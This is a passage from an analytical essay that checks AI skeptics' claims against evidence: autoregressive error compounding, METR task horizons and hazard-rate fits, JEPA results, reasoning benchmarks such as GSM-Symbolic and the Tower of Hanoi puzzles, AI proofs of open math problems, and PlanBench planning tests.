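LeCun now bases most of his argument on this gap. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that language had turned out to be easy for machines and the real world hard, and gave robots and self-driving cars as examples, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He accepted that LLMs are excellent at programming and mathematics, and attributed this to the predictable sequences in those fields. This position is easier to defend than his 2022 one, because a model can't refute it by writing a correct sentence about a table.

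There is also a little evidence against the claim. *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026) describes experiments in which GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model trained on text and images, moved around and looked through a camera. When it moved forward and lost sight of an object, it correctly inferred where the object should be. In another task it had to knock over a toy penguin. After hitting it, the model backed up to see whether the penguin had fallen, and if not, it struck and checked again.

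That takes more than repeating sentences about penguins, because the model had to connect its movements with what the camera showed next. The researchers saw it as evidence of some spatial and physical understanding, but they called the study short and exploratory, with one model and few tasks, and asked for more controlled experiments. Backing up to look is also a routine that a model could have learned from written instructions. A harder test would use unfamiliar objects that slide, roll or tip in unexpected ways, and would count how often the model predicts the result before touching them.

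## The claim that errors multiply until long outputs fail

Another of LeCun's arguments against LLMs does not depend on the kind of data they are trained on. An autoregressive model bases each token on the ones before it, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for everything that follows. In 2023 he expressed this as a formula that he thought ruled out reliable long answers. LeCun (2024) wrote "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" on a slide for a talk at Harvard.

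A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces the tweets in which he explained it. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If e is the same for every token and errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

| Chance of error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
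| 1% | 0.37 | 0.00004 | effectively 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A thousand tokens is roughly 750 words, so a model with a 1% error rate per token would almost never get through two pages without going wrong. Making the error rate ten times smaller would only make the manageable length ten times longer. LeCun accepted that training could reduce the error rate but said it could not eliminate the problem. He thought a solution would require LLMs that were fluent but not autoregressive.

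By that reasoning the argument covers reasoning models too, though this is uncertain. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), an attendee's notes on a talk LeCun gave that May, includes the remark that a planner or a chain of thought (intermediate steps that the model writes out) could solve the problem. It isn't clear whether the remark was LeCun's or the note-taker's. If it was LeCun's, he had already exempted something close to a reasoning model.

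### What the formula assumes

The mathematics is correct, as *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts, but it relies on three assumptions: that e is constant, that errors are independent, and that an answer can't recover once it has gone wrong. LeCun has conceded part of this. In a 2024 interview with Fridman he called independence a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

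A constant e is unrealistic because some tokens are much harder to get right than others. In a computer program, many tokens just close a bracket or finish a variable's name. Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains only ten tokens where the model could plausibly go wrong, each with a 1% chance of error. The whole answer is then correct 90% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had a 1% chance of error, it would be correct 0.004% of the time. The chance of a correct answer therefore depends on the number of difficult tokens, and a long text may contain fairly few.

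Errors also tend to occur together, since a model that misreads a question will probably get most of the answer wrong. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has evidence that success depends heavily on the particular task. It normally runs each test task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks.

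LeCun's argument doesn't require errors to be independent, though. Each token has some chance of being wrong given that every token before it was right, and multiplying the chances of avoiding an error gives the exact probability of a correct answer. That probability still shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer if the chance of an error never drops below some fixed minimum, however small. His conclusion may not hold if errors become steadily rarer as the answer goes on.

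The assumption that models can't recover from errors is the weakest of the three. GPT-4 corrected its first answer to LeCun's gear puzzle once a user told it to work step by step, and reasoning models often recheck their work unprompted. If a model corrects 99% of its errors, an e of 1% effectively becomes 0.01%, and a 1,000-token answer is right about 90% of the time. However, a model can only correct the errors it detects.

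Tools can help models correct their errors. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the agent gets each step right half the time, and a reliable test shows when it has failed. With one attempt per step, it has practically no chance of finishing. If it can try each step up to ten times, it fails a given step only once in 1,024 times and completes the whole job 91% of the time. This estimate is optimistic, since an agent that fails once may well fail again for the same reason. Still, proof-checking programs give similar help in mathematics, where AI has produced very long proofs with every step verified.

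Reinforcement learning makes models more likely to recover from mistakes. A model trained only to predict human writing gets few examples of a mistake followed by its correction, because authors usually delete their mistakes before publishing. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, including its mistakes, so it can learn to check a step or start again. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 paper by METR researchers, attributed much of the growth in the length of tasks that models could do to their becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

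This may work less well when answers are hard to check. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reported that progress sped up around when the first reasoning models came out in 2024, but warned that tasks with hard-to-verify answers may not have seen the same speedup.

LeCun could reply that all these methods only make e smaller, which he had always said was possible. But he had also said that a solution required giving up autoregression, and these systems still write one token at a time.

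### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR works it out in four steps:

1. It pays experienced professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. It gives the same tasks to an AI agent and records how often the agent succeeds.
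3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the time a person needs.
4. It finds the point where the curve crosses 50%.

An agent with a 27-hour horizon may work for less than 27 hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, since many workers could split them. Its typical long task is something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts. Such tasks are a good test of LeCun's argument because an early error can ruin the later work.

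In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. METR needed the new tasks because it considered its old set unreliable for horizons above 16 hours.

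The trend is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by more than a factor of two in either direction.

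Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can complete also don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

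A bigger limitation is that METR's headline figures come from tasks a computer can score. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

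### Does success decay as the formula predicts?

METR's data also show how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model explained them well. It gives an agent the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a person would need. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. If h is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

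2^(−t/h)

This has the same form as LeCun's formula, with minutes of human work in place of tokens, and h is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. The longest task an agent can do at some other success rate p is h × log₂(1/p). An agent that completes half of its 27-hour tasks would therefore reach 80% success only on tasks of about 8.7 hours or less, and 99% only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less.

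Even the constant-hazard assumption can overstate reliability on shorter tasks, as it does for GPT-5. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Ord's formula, which assumes a constant hazard, would predict 44 minutes at 80%.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. He credited the analyst Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve (a Weibull distribution) to the same kind of data. One can write it as

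2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original formula, and when k is below 1, the hazard falls as a task goes on. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. With k at 0.6, GPT-5's predicted 80% horizon is 21 minutes, much closer to the measured 25 minutes.

Hamilton's estimates are older than the newest models, but k had hardly changed as earlier models improved. If it is still about 0.6, a 27-hour horizon has quite different implications:

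| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Longest task at 99% success | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Success rate on a 270-hour task | 0.1% | 6% |

The falling hazard makes near-perfect reliability harder to reach, but it also makes success on very long tasks more likely than LeCun's formula suggests. This may be because models are good at some kinds of work and bad at others, so they would fail some tasks even when they are short and complete others even when they are long. People have a still lower k of about 0.37, so a person with the same 27-hour horizon would complete about 20% of 270-hour tasks.

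Nobody has measured the 99% horizon well. METR doesn't report one because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord warned that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the type of curve METR uses, and that the data don't show which is right.

Other evidence suggests that success also falls quickly on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with a projection based on METR's chart. The projected 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The projection was unusually high, since METR's 27-hour figure is for 50% success. But even the 8.7 hours from Ord's original formula is over 40 times as long as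 12 minutes. Real work is messier than METR's tasks and depends more on background knowledge, which could explain much of the gap.

LeCun was therefore right that success declines with length, and neither of Ord's curves levels off above zero. But he underestimated how much a lower e would help. Under the constant-hazard model, a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes means a 26% chance of failure per hour of human work, and a 27-hour horizon means 2.5%. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough. If the failure rate keeps halving every few months, the manageable length will keep doubling, and this has not required giving up autoregression. The fair verdict on the argument is "narrowed", because it describes a real difficulty with long, unchecked work but not a barrier that only a different kind of model could overcome.

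### The forecast that LLMs will be obsolete

In June 2023 LeCun expected, based on this argument, that autoregressive LLMs would disappear within five years. At Davos in January 2025 he again gave them five years at most, but this time he said only that nobody sensible would then use them as the central component of an AI system. This narrower prediction allows for a system in which an LLM handles language while something else makes the decisions.

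By 2026 he was making a different claim. In July he told a Paris conference that LLMs were useful but would not lead to real intelligence, Dina reported. His five-year estimate at Brown University that April was about progress towards human-level intelligence, not about when people would stop using LLMs.

| Date | Claim | Deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Autoregressive LLMs will disappear | June 2028 | Held so far, but likely to fail |
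| January 2025 | Nobody sensible will use them as the central component of an AI system | January 2030 | Held so far |
| April 2026 | At best, researchers will be convinced they are on a good path to human-level intelligence | April 2031 | Held so far |

The 2023 forecast has 18 months left, and the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are both LLMs. LeCun's later timetable doesn't support the forecast either. A new kind of system could replace LLMs without reaching human-level intelligence, but it would have to become good enough for everyday use very soon.

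The 2025 forecast has more time, and its wording needs a stricter test. A reasonable rule is that it fails if the most widely used AI assistants in January 2030 still rely mainly on an LLM to decide what to do. The 2026 claim is much safer because "at best" allows for slower progress, so only a faster breakthrough could prove it wrong.

### What JEPA has shown so far

At AMI Labs, LeCun is pursuing his proposed replacement, a world model built on JEPA, which predicts simplified descriptions instead of every detail. A world model can also accumulate errors when it plans many steps ahead, because it feeds its predictions back into itself. A robot can correct these errors by looking at what actually happened, much as a coding agent can by running its program.

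JEPA's most widely discussed recent result concerns whether models that learn from different kinds of data come to represent the world in the same way, and has little to do with planning. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that, under idealized conditions, separately trained JEPAs for images and text will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation. The main condition is that each model trains on pairs of observations of the same scene, such as two captions of one photograph.

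The test used about a thousand images with matching texts. For each item, it measured the overlap between the ten nearest neighbors according to an image model and the ten nearest according to a text model. A JEPA with 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 0.184, while Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. Chance is about 0.01. On the same collection of text, the JEPA also needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-token prediction to reach the same score.

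This is good evidence that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn representations that match those of an image model. The comparison on identical text rules out the possibility that the JEPA merely had better data. However, much of the benefit came from the choice of pairs. When Balestriero and LeCun trained a JEPA on different fragments of the same text, it scored lower than next-token prediction (0.063 against 0.079 after training on text from 50 million images). The better version learned partly from captions written by an LLM-based image captioner.

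The result was also easy to exaggerate. Cadot (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* that an AI influencer responded to it by announcing that LeCun had been right. But a score of 0.184 means that fewer than two in ten neighbors matched, and neither model had to answer a question or complete a task in the test. The proof doesn't cover models that predict the effects of actions, which LeCun wants to use for planning.

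Robot control is closer to that goal. *JEPA Dots* (2026) describes a compact system that uses one representation to predict how a scene will change and another to represent the instructed task. The system succeeded on 84.9% of manipulation tasks, compared with 68.8% and 69.9% for two systems built on an earlier JEPA model. JEPA-based robot control is therefore improving, but it is hard to say whether it was better than rival models that combine vision, language and action, because their results came from different test procedures.

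## The claim that language models cannot reason or discover anything new

An LLM could in principle write long, correct answers without working anything out, just by recalling and recombining what people had already written. Skeptics have often described LLMs in roughly this way. Marcus did so twice in 2022 and LeCun did so in 2025, each time specifically enough to check at least part of the claim.

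### The wall that Marcus saw in 2022

Marcus published the best-known version of this claim, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in Nautilus in March 2022, more than eight months before ChatGPT came out. He described deep learning as a technique for recognizing patterns, fine for tagging photos but not for driving a car. He wrote that GPT-3 could not "reason about the most basic everyday phenomena", and that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

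His evidence included research on models larger than GPT-3, which found that increasing size had begun to bring smaller gains in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon for each game played. A program that followed explicit symbolic rules outscored the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

Marcus wanted hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with rules that work on any input, like the rules of algebra. He counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a hybrid because it used neural networks alongside a traditional search through possible moves.

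The remark about diminishing returns is a prediction, unlike the remark about GPT-3, which described the present. The prediction was wrong about reasoning. The essay mocked GPT-3's output that grape juice would kill someone, and four and a half years later AI was proving famous conjectures. Marcus hedged with "perhaps", so he should be judged less harshly than the headline suggests.

He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. It did argue that, but it also said scaling was already faltering in reasoning and common sense. A better defense is that reasoning models improved through reinforcement learning as well as size, so making models bigger might not have been enough. This could defend a claim about scaling but not one about deep learning, because reasoning models are still deep neural networks.

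In a reply that Astral Codex Ten quoted, Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. This claim is much harder to score, because people would first have to agree on what a model with that problem would be unable to do.

### His predictions about GPT-4

Marcus made seven predictions in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4* on Christmas Day 2022, about three months before GPT-4 came out. He expected the model to amaze people. Having learned from what happened to his GPT-2 prompts, he also expected it to solve many of the specific examples that had defeated earlier models. But he predicted that its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would still be unreliable, especially in longer and more complex situations.

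GPT-4's wrong first answer to LeCun's gear puzzle fits that prediction, but one puzzle is weak evidence. Researchers at Apple and Washington State University provided much stronger evidence in October 2024.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, into templates. They generated 50 versions of each question with different names and numbers but the same solution steps. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but isn't.

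In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The researchers tested 25 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
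|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that LLMs cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead copy reasoning steps from their training data. The score changes they found after altering the names and numbers in questions are only weak evidence for this, because a model that is 95% accurate can easily score 93 or 97 on 100 questions by luck. Other researchers argued that the original comparison used the wrong statistical test. Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that the differences were not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but replied that more statistical testing would add little to their main point.

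The irrelevant clauses had a far larger effect, too large to be due to chance. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question that lacked the distracting clause usually didn't help much. This is good evidence that the models of 2024 were easy to mislead.

The results are weaker evidence that the models couldn't reason. Some of the added clauses could mislead a person too. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader might reasonably wonder why the question mentions it. The researchers thought a schoolchild who understood the math wouldn't be confused by new names, but they didn't test any. The better models' scores also fell less. With an irrelevant clause added, Phi-3-mini scored 63 points lower than on the ordinary new versions, GPT-4o 32 points lower, and o1-preview,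 an early reasoning model, 15 points lower.

Marcus's prediction about GPT-4's reasoning held. GPT-4o, a later model in the same family, answered 95% of the familiar questions correctly but struggled with small additions, much as he had said GPT-4 would. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus also judged that his GPT-4 predictions had largely held for every model released in 2024, except for the seventh prediction, which was still pending.

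Marcus's seventh prediction was that scaling would help only up to a point, and that within a decade the field would shift its focus to combining LLMs with many other techniques. The prediction runs to the end of 2032 and has held so far. The spread of agents that run code and use other software somewhat supports it, although Marcus also expected systems with much more built-in knowledge.

He was confident enough to publish nearly the same essay again with "GPT-5" in place of "GPT-4", as he disclosed in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*. Changing the model makes it a new prediction, so the success of the original can't show that later models will also reason unreliably.

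### Apple's puzzle experiments

In June 2025 an overlapping team at Apple tested reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time, and a program checked every move. They mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without extended reasoning, using 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

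One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In another puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

On easy puzzles, models without extended reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped at medium sizes, and at larger sizes every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help, even though they then only had to carry it out.

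Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. The Apple team concluded that reasoning models might be hitting "fundamental barriers".

Lawsen (2025) replied within days with several objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, wrote most of the paper.

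**Some puzzles had no solution.** The river crossing is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the checker marked every attempt as a failure. This serious mistake invalidates those results, but not the failures with three pairs, because that puzzle has a solution.

**Models may have run out of room or stopped early.** Lawsen estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. However, the models began to fail at eight disks, where the list of moves needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this gap and suggested that models had chosen to stop, quoting one model's statement that it would cut the list short. That may explain some failures, but it doesn't explain illegal moves, and Claude's first error with 10 disks often came around move 100.

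**Models could write a program instead.** Lawsen asked several models, including the newer Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did this very accurately, but the test was too small for firm conclusions. A person could also reasonably prefer writing a program to listing 32,767 moves. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have remembered it. The Apple experiment had already given the models the method, and they had trouble following it by hand.

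Lawsen also argued that the number of moves is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty, because each Tower of Hanoi move follows from a simple rule while other puzzles require a search. Shojaee and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They pointed out that an 11-move river crossing has far fewer possibilities to search than a 255-move Tower of Hanoi, and suspected that the models had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle during training.

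If they are right, the models depended heavily on familiar examples, as skeptics had said. But results from a handful of models from one period can't show that a limit is permanent, and Shojaee and colleagues acknowledged that their puzzles covered only a narrow part of reasoning. AI soon faced a much harder test in mathematics, where it began working on problems that had no known solution to copy.

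### From olympiad problems to open ones

In a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that simply scaling up LLMs would not produce human-level AI. He expected LLMs to be systems with huge memories that could retrieve existing solutions but not invent solutions to new problems. He also thought they were bad at asking the right questions.

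A fair rule is to count the claim about solutions as false if an LLM solves an open problem with an argument that nobody had published. Solving problems from school tests and competitions doesn't count, however hard they are.

In April 2025, Davis and Marcus warned in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* that models might do well on math tests because the problems had leaked into their training data. That July, experimental LLMs from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading math contest for high school students, which was enough for a gold medal.

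Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that AI models' medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad showed little progress, because the five problems they solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* added that AI models often generate several solutions and submit the best, which human contestants can't do. Both points are reasonable, but the medals are still evidence against the idea that LLMs can only repeat answers they have seen.

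LeCun's description closely fitted the next big announcement. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president wrote that GPT-5 had solved 10 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks those problems, objected. He had listed them as open only because he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. LeCun said that OpenAI's researchers had been "hoisted by their own GPTards" (Ha, 2025, *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math*).

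Seven months later an OpenAI model found something new. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For nearly 80 years mathematicians believed that the best arrangements looked roughly like square grids, and the model disproved this. Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, called the result "clearly impressive", though he had reservations. The model could hardly have retrieved a solution that contradicted what mathematicians believed, so LeCun's claim had failed by May 2026, about a year after he made it.

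OpenAI released far more results on October 6, 2026. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), an unreleased model had produced 372 results that solved open problems or made substantial progress on them. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI estimated in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of reasoning in ChatGPT Pro.

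One of the results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is computationally intractable in general to find answers even slightly better than those a standard method gives. A computer has checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a machine can verify.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In messages that her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she said the paper "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones specialists use. She also found the paper appallingly written, with irrelevant citations and a lot of unexplained borrowing from earlier work. Mathematicians borrow from earlier work too, and the borrowing doesn't account for the new code.

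The model also answered a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked in 2007, whether a quantum computer with the right source of ordinary yes-or-no answers could efficiently carry out any quantum operation. Most researchers had guessed that it could not, but the model proved that it could.

Some of the advances are tiny in practical terms. For example, the new method for multiplying large numbers beats a barrier that had stood since the 1960s, but by an extremely small margin. Aaronson knew of no immediate practical use for any of the results, but expected people to find uses once they understood the ideas. At the time of the release, almost nobody understood any of the proofs.

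In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the company's AI, Claude, had helped find it. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean long, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

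People and AI contributed quite different things in each case:

| Case | What people did | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, July 2025 | Wrote problems whose solutions they knew | Solved five of the six |
| Erdős problems, October 2025 | Solved them in earlier papers | Found the papers |
| OpenAI's release, October 2026 | Posed the problems and, for most results, gave one agent one prompt | Found the proofs |
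| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Posed the problem, and Alpöge guided the approach | Helped find the proof and did more than Alpöge near the end |

A few famous successes may not represent mathematics as a whole. In December 2026 the LessWrong writer djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted how many of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in papers had been resolved. AI-driven work had helped resolve 32 in six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025.

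AI results don't appear to be mostly counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs of general statements. In the same analysis, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

### What remains of the retrieval claim

OpenAI hasn't described the architecture of its model, so LeCun could object that the new systems aren't LLMs in the sense he meant. But mathematicians with little reason to flatter the AI companies call these systems LLMs. In a declaration published in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, sharply criticized AI companies yet said that LLMs could now solve major outstanding problems in many fields.

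LeCun no longer disputes that LLMs are excellent at mathematics. At a Paris conference in July 2026, he instead emphasized that they are "completely useless" with real signals such as industrial video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. He may be right about video, but that doesn't support the claim that LLMs can't invent solutions.

The claim that language models cannot reason or discover anything new has failed. LeCun's narrower remark about scaling has held so far, because developers have also changed how they train models and nobody has shown that scaling alone would produce human-level AI.

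His remark about asking the right questions has also held up better. People, including Riemann, Erdős and Aaronson, posed the problems, and deciding what is worth proving is a large part of a mathematician's work. The model behind the Unique Games proof had to invent intermediate steps, including the strange new code, so it must have formulated some smaller problems itself. None of these cases tested whether a model can meet the much higher standard of choosing a problem that changes the direction of a field.

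### Marcus's answer to the October results

The day after OpenAI's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system might be a real step towards AGI, or that OpenAI might just have made clever use of Lean and synthetic (computer-generated) training data in a "verifiable domain", where a program can check the answers. In the second case, the system might have no ability beyond mathematics.

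Marcus complained that OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about the model's architecture, training or failure rate. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, he and Davis had raised a similar objection to the olympiad results. The criticism was fair, though OpenAI said it was publishing statistics on attempted problems, estimates of computing use and 10 summaries of the model's reasoning. Marcus said he had written in extreme haste before a flight.

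His suggestion about Lean fits his 2022 essay. Lean follows explicit symbolic rules, so a neural network that repeatedly submitted attempts to Lean and revised them would be a hybrid by the standard he applied to AlphaGo. If the model worked this way, the results would support the kind of system he had recommended. But some of the 372 results had no Lean proof when OpenAI released them, and the company planned to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them. The model therefore probably found at least some of its proofs without Lean checking each attempt, although Lean could still have played a large part in its training.

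The suggestion about verifiable domains is harder to reconcile with his earlier writing. In 2022 he argued for hybrids partly because deep learning struggled "even in domains as orderly as arithmetic". That argument treated performance in an orderly domain as evidence of ability, so recent success in one should also count as evidence.

Explaining how a model learned to prove theorems also can't show that it can't prove them. Students learn from exercises with checked answers too, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. So the argument can't defend the old claim within mathematics, and instead replaces that claim with a narrower one, that a model's reasoning may not carry over to work that no program can check.

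That claim is worth taking seriously, because METR and Epoch AI have both found that models do worse on some work that is hard to score automatically, such as designing useful AI evaluations. But "no generality whatsoever" is so strong that one clear case in which the same training improved reasoning elsewhere would refute it. Marcus also didn't commit to it, since he allowed that the system might be a step towards AGI. His remark can't be tested as a prediction, because it is consistent with either outcome.

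He could make it testable by choosing a field where experts can recognize a good new idea but no program can. Researchers could then give OpenAI's model and an earlier one the same open questions and have experts compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. OpenAI says it is working to release the model, which would let people outside the company run the test.

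## The claim that language models cannot plan

Planning is another field in which a program can check the answers, and Kambhampati has tested LLMs on it since 2022. His claim that they cannot plan is easier to assess than most because he published his test problems, results and reasons.

### What counts as a plan

Researchers in automated planning define a plan more strictly than people do in everyday speech, where it can be a rough list that nobody checks for conflicts. A planning problem has an initial state (the facts true at the start), a goal (the facts that must be true at the end) and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal without violating any preconditions. Researchers write problems and plans in a formal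 language, so a program such as VAL can check a proposed plan step by step.

The best-known example is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can hold only one block and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. In one problem, the red block starts on the blue one and the yellow block on the orange one. The goal is to have orange on red. GPT-4 gave this plan:

1. Take yellow off orange.
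2. Put yellow on the table.
3. Take red off blue.
4. Put red on the table.
5. Pick up orange.
6. Stack orange on red.

The plan works, although steps 3 and 4 are unnecessary. If GPT-4 had left out step 2, the plan would have failed immediately, because the hand would still have been holding the yellow block.

### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

The example comes from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark from Kambhampati's group. Its main test has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. InstructGPT-3, an early OpenAI model, solved 6.8% of them. GPT-4, which the group added later, solved 34.3%.

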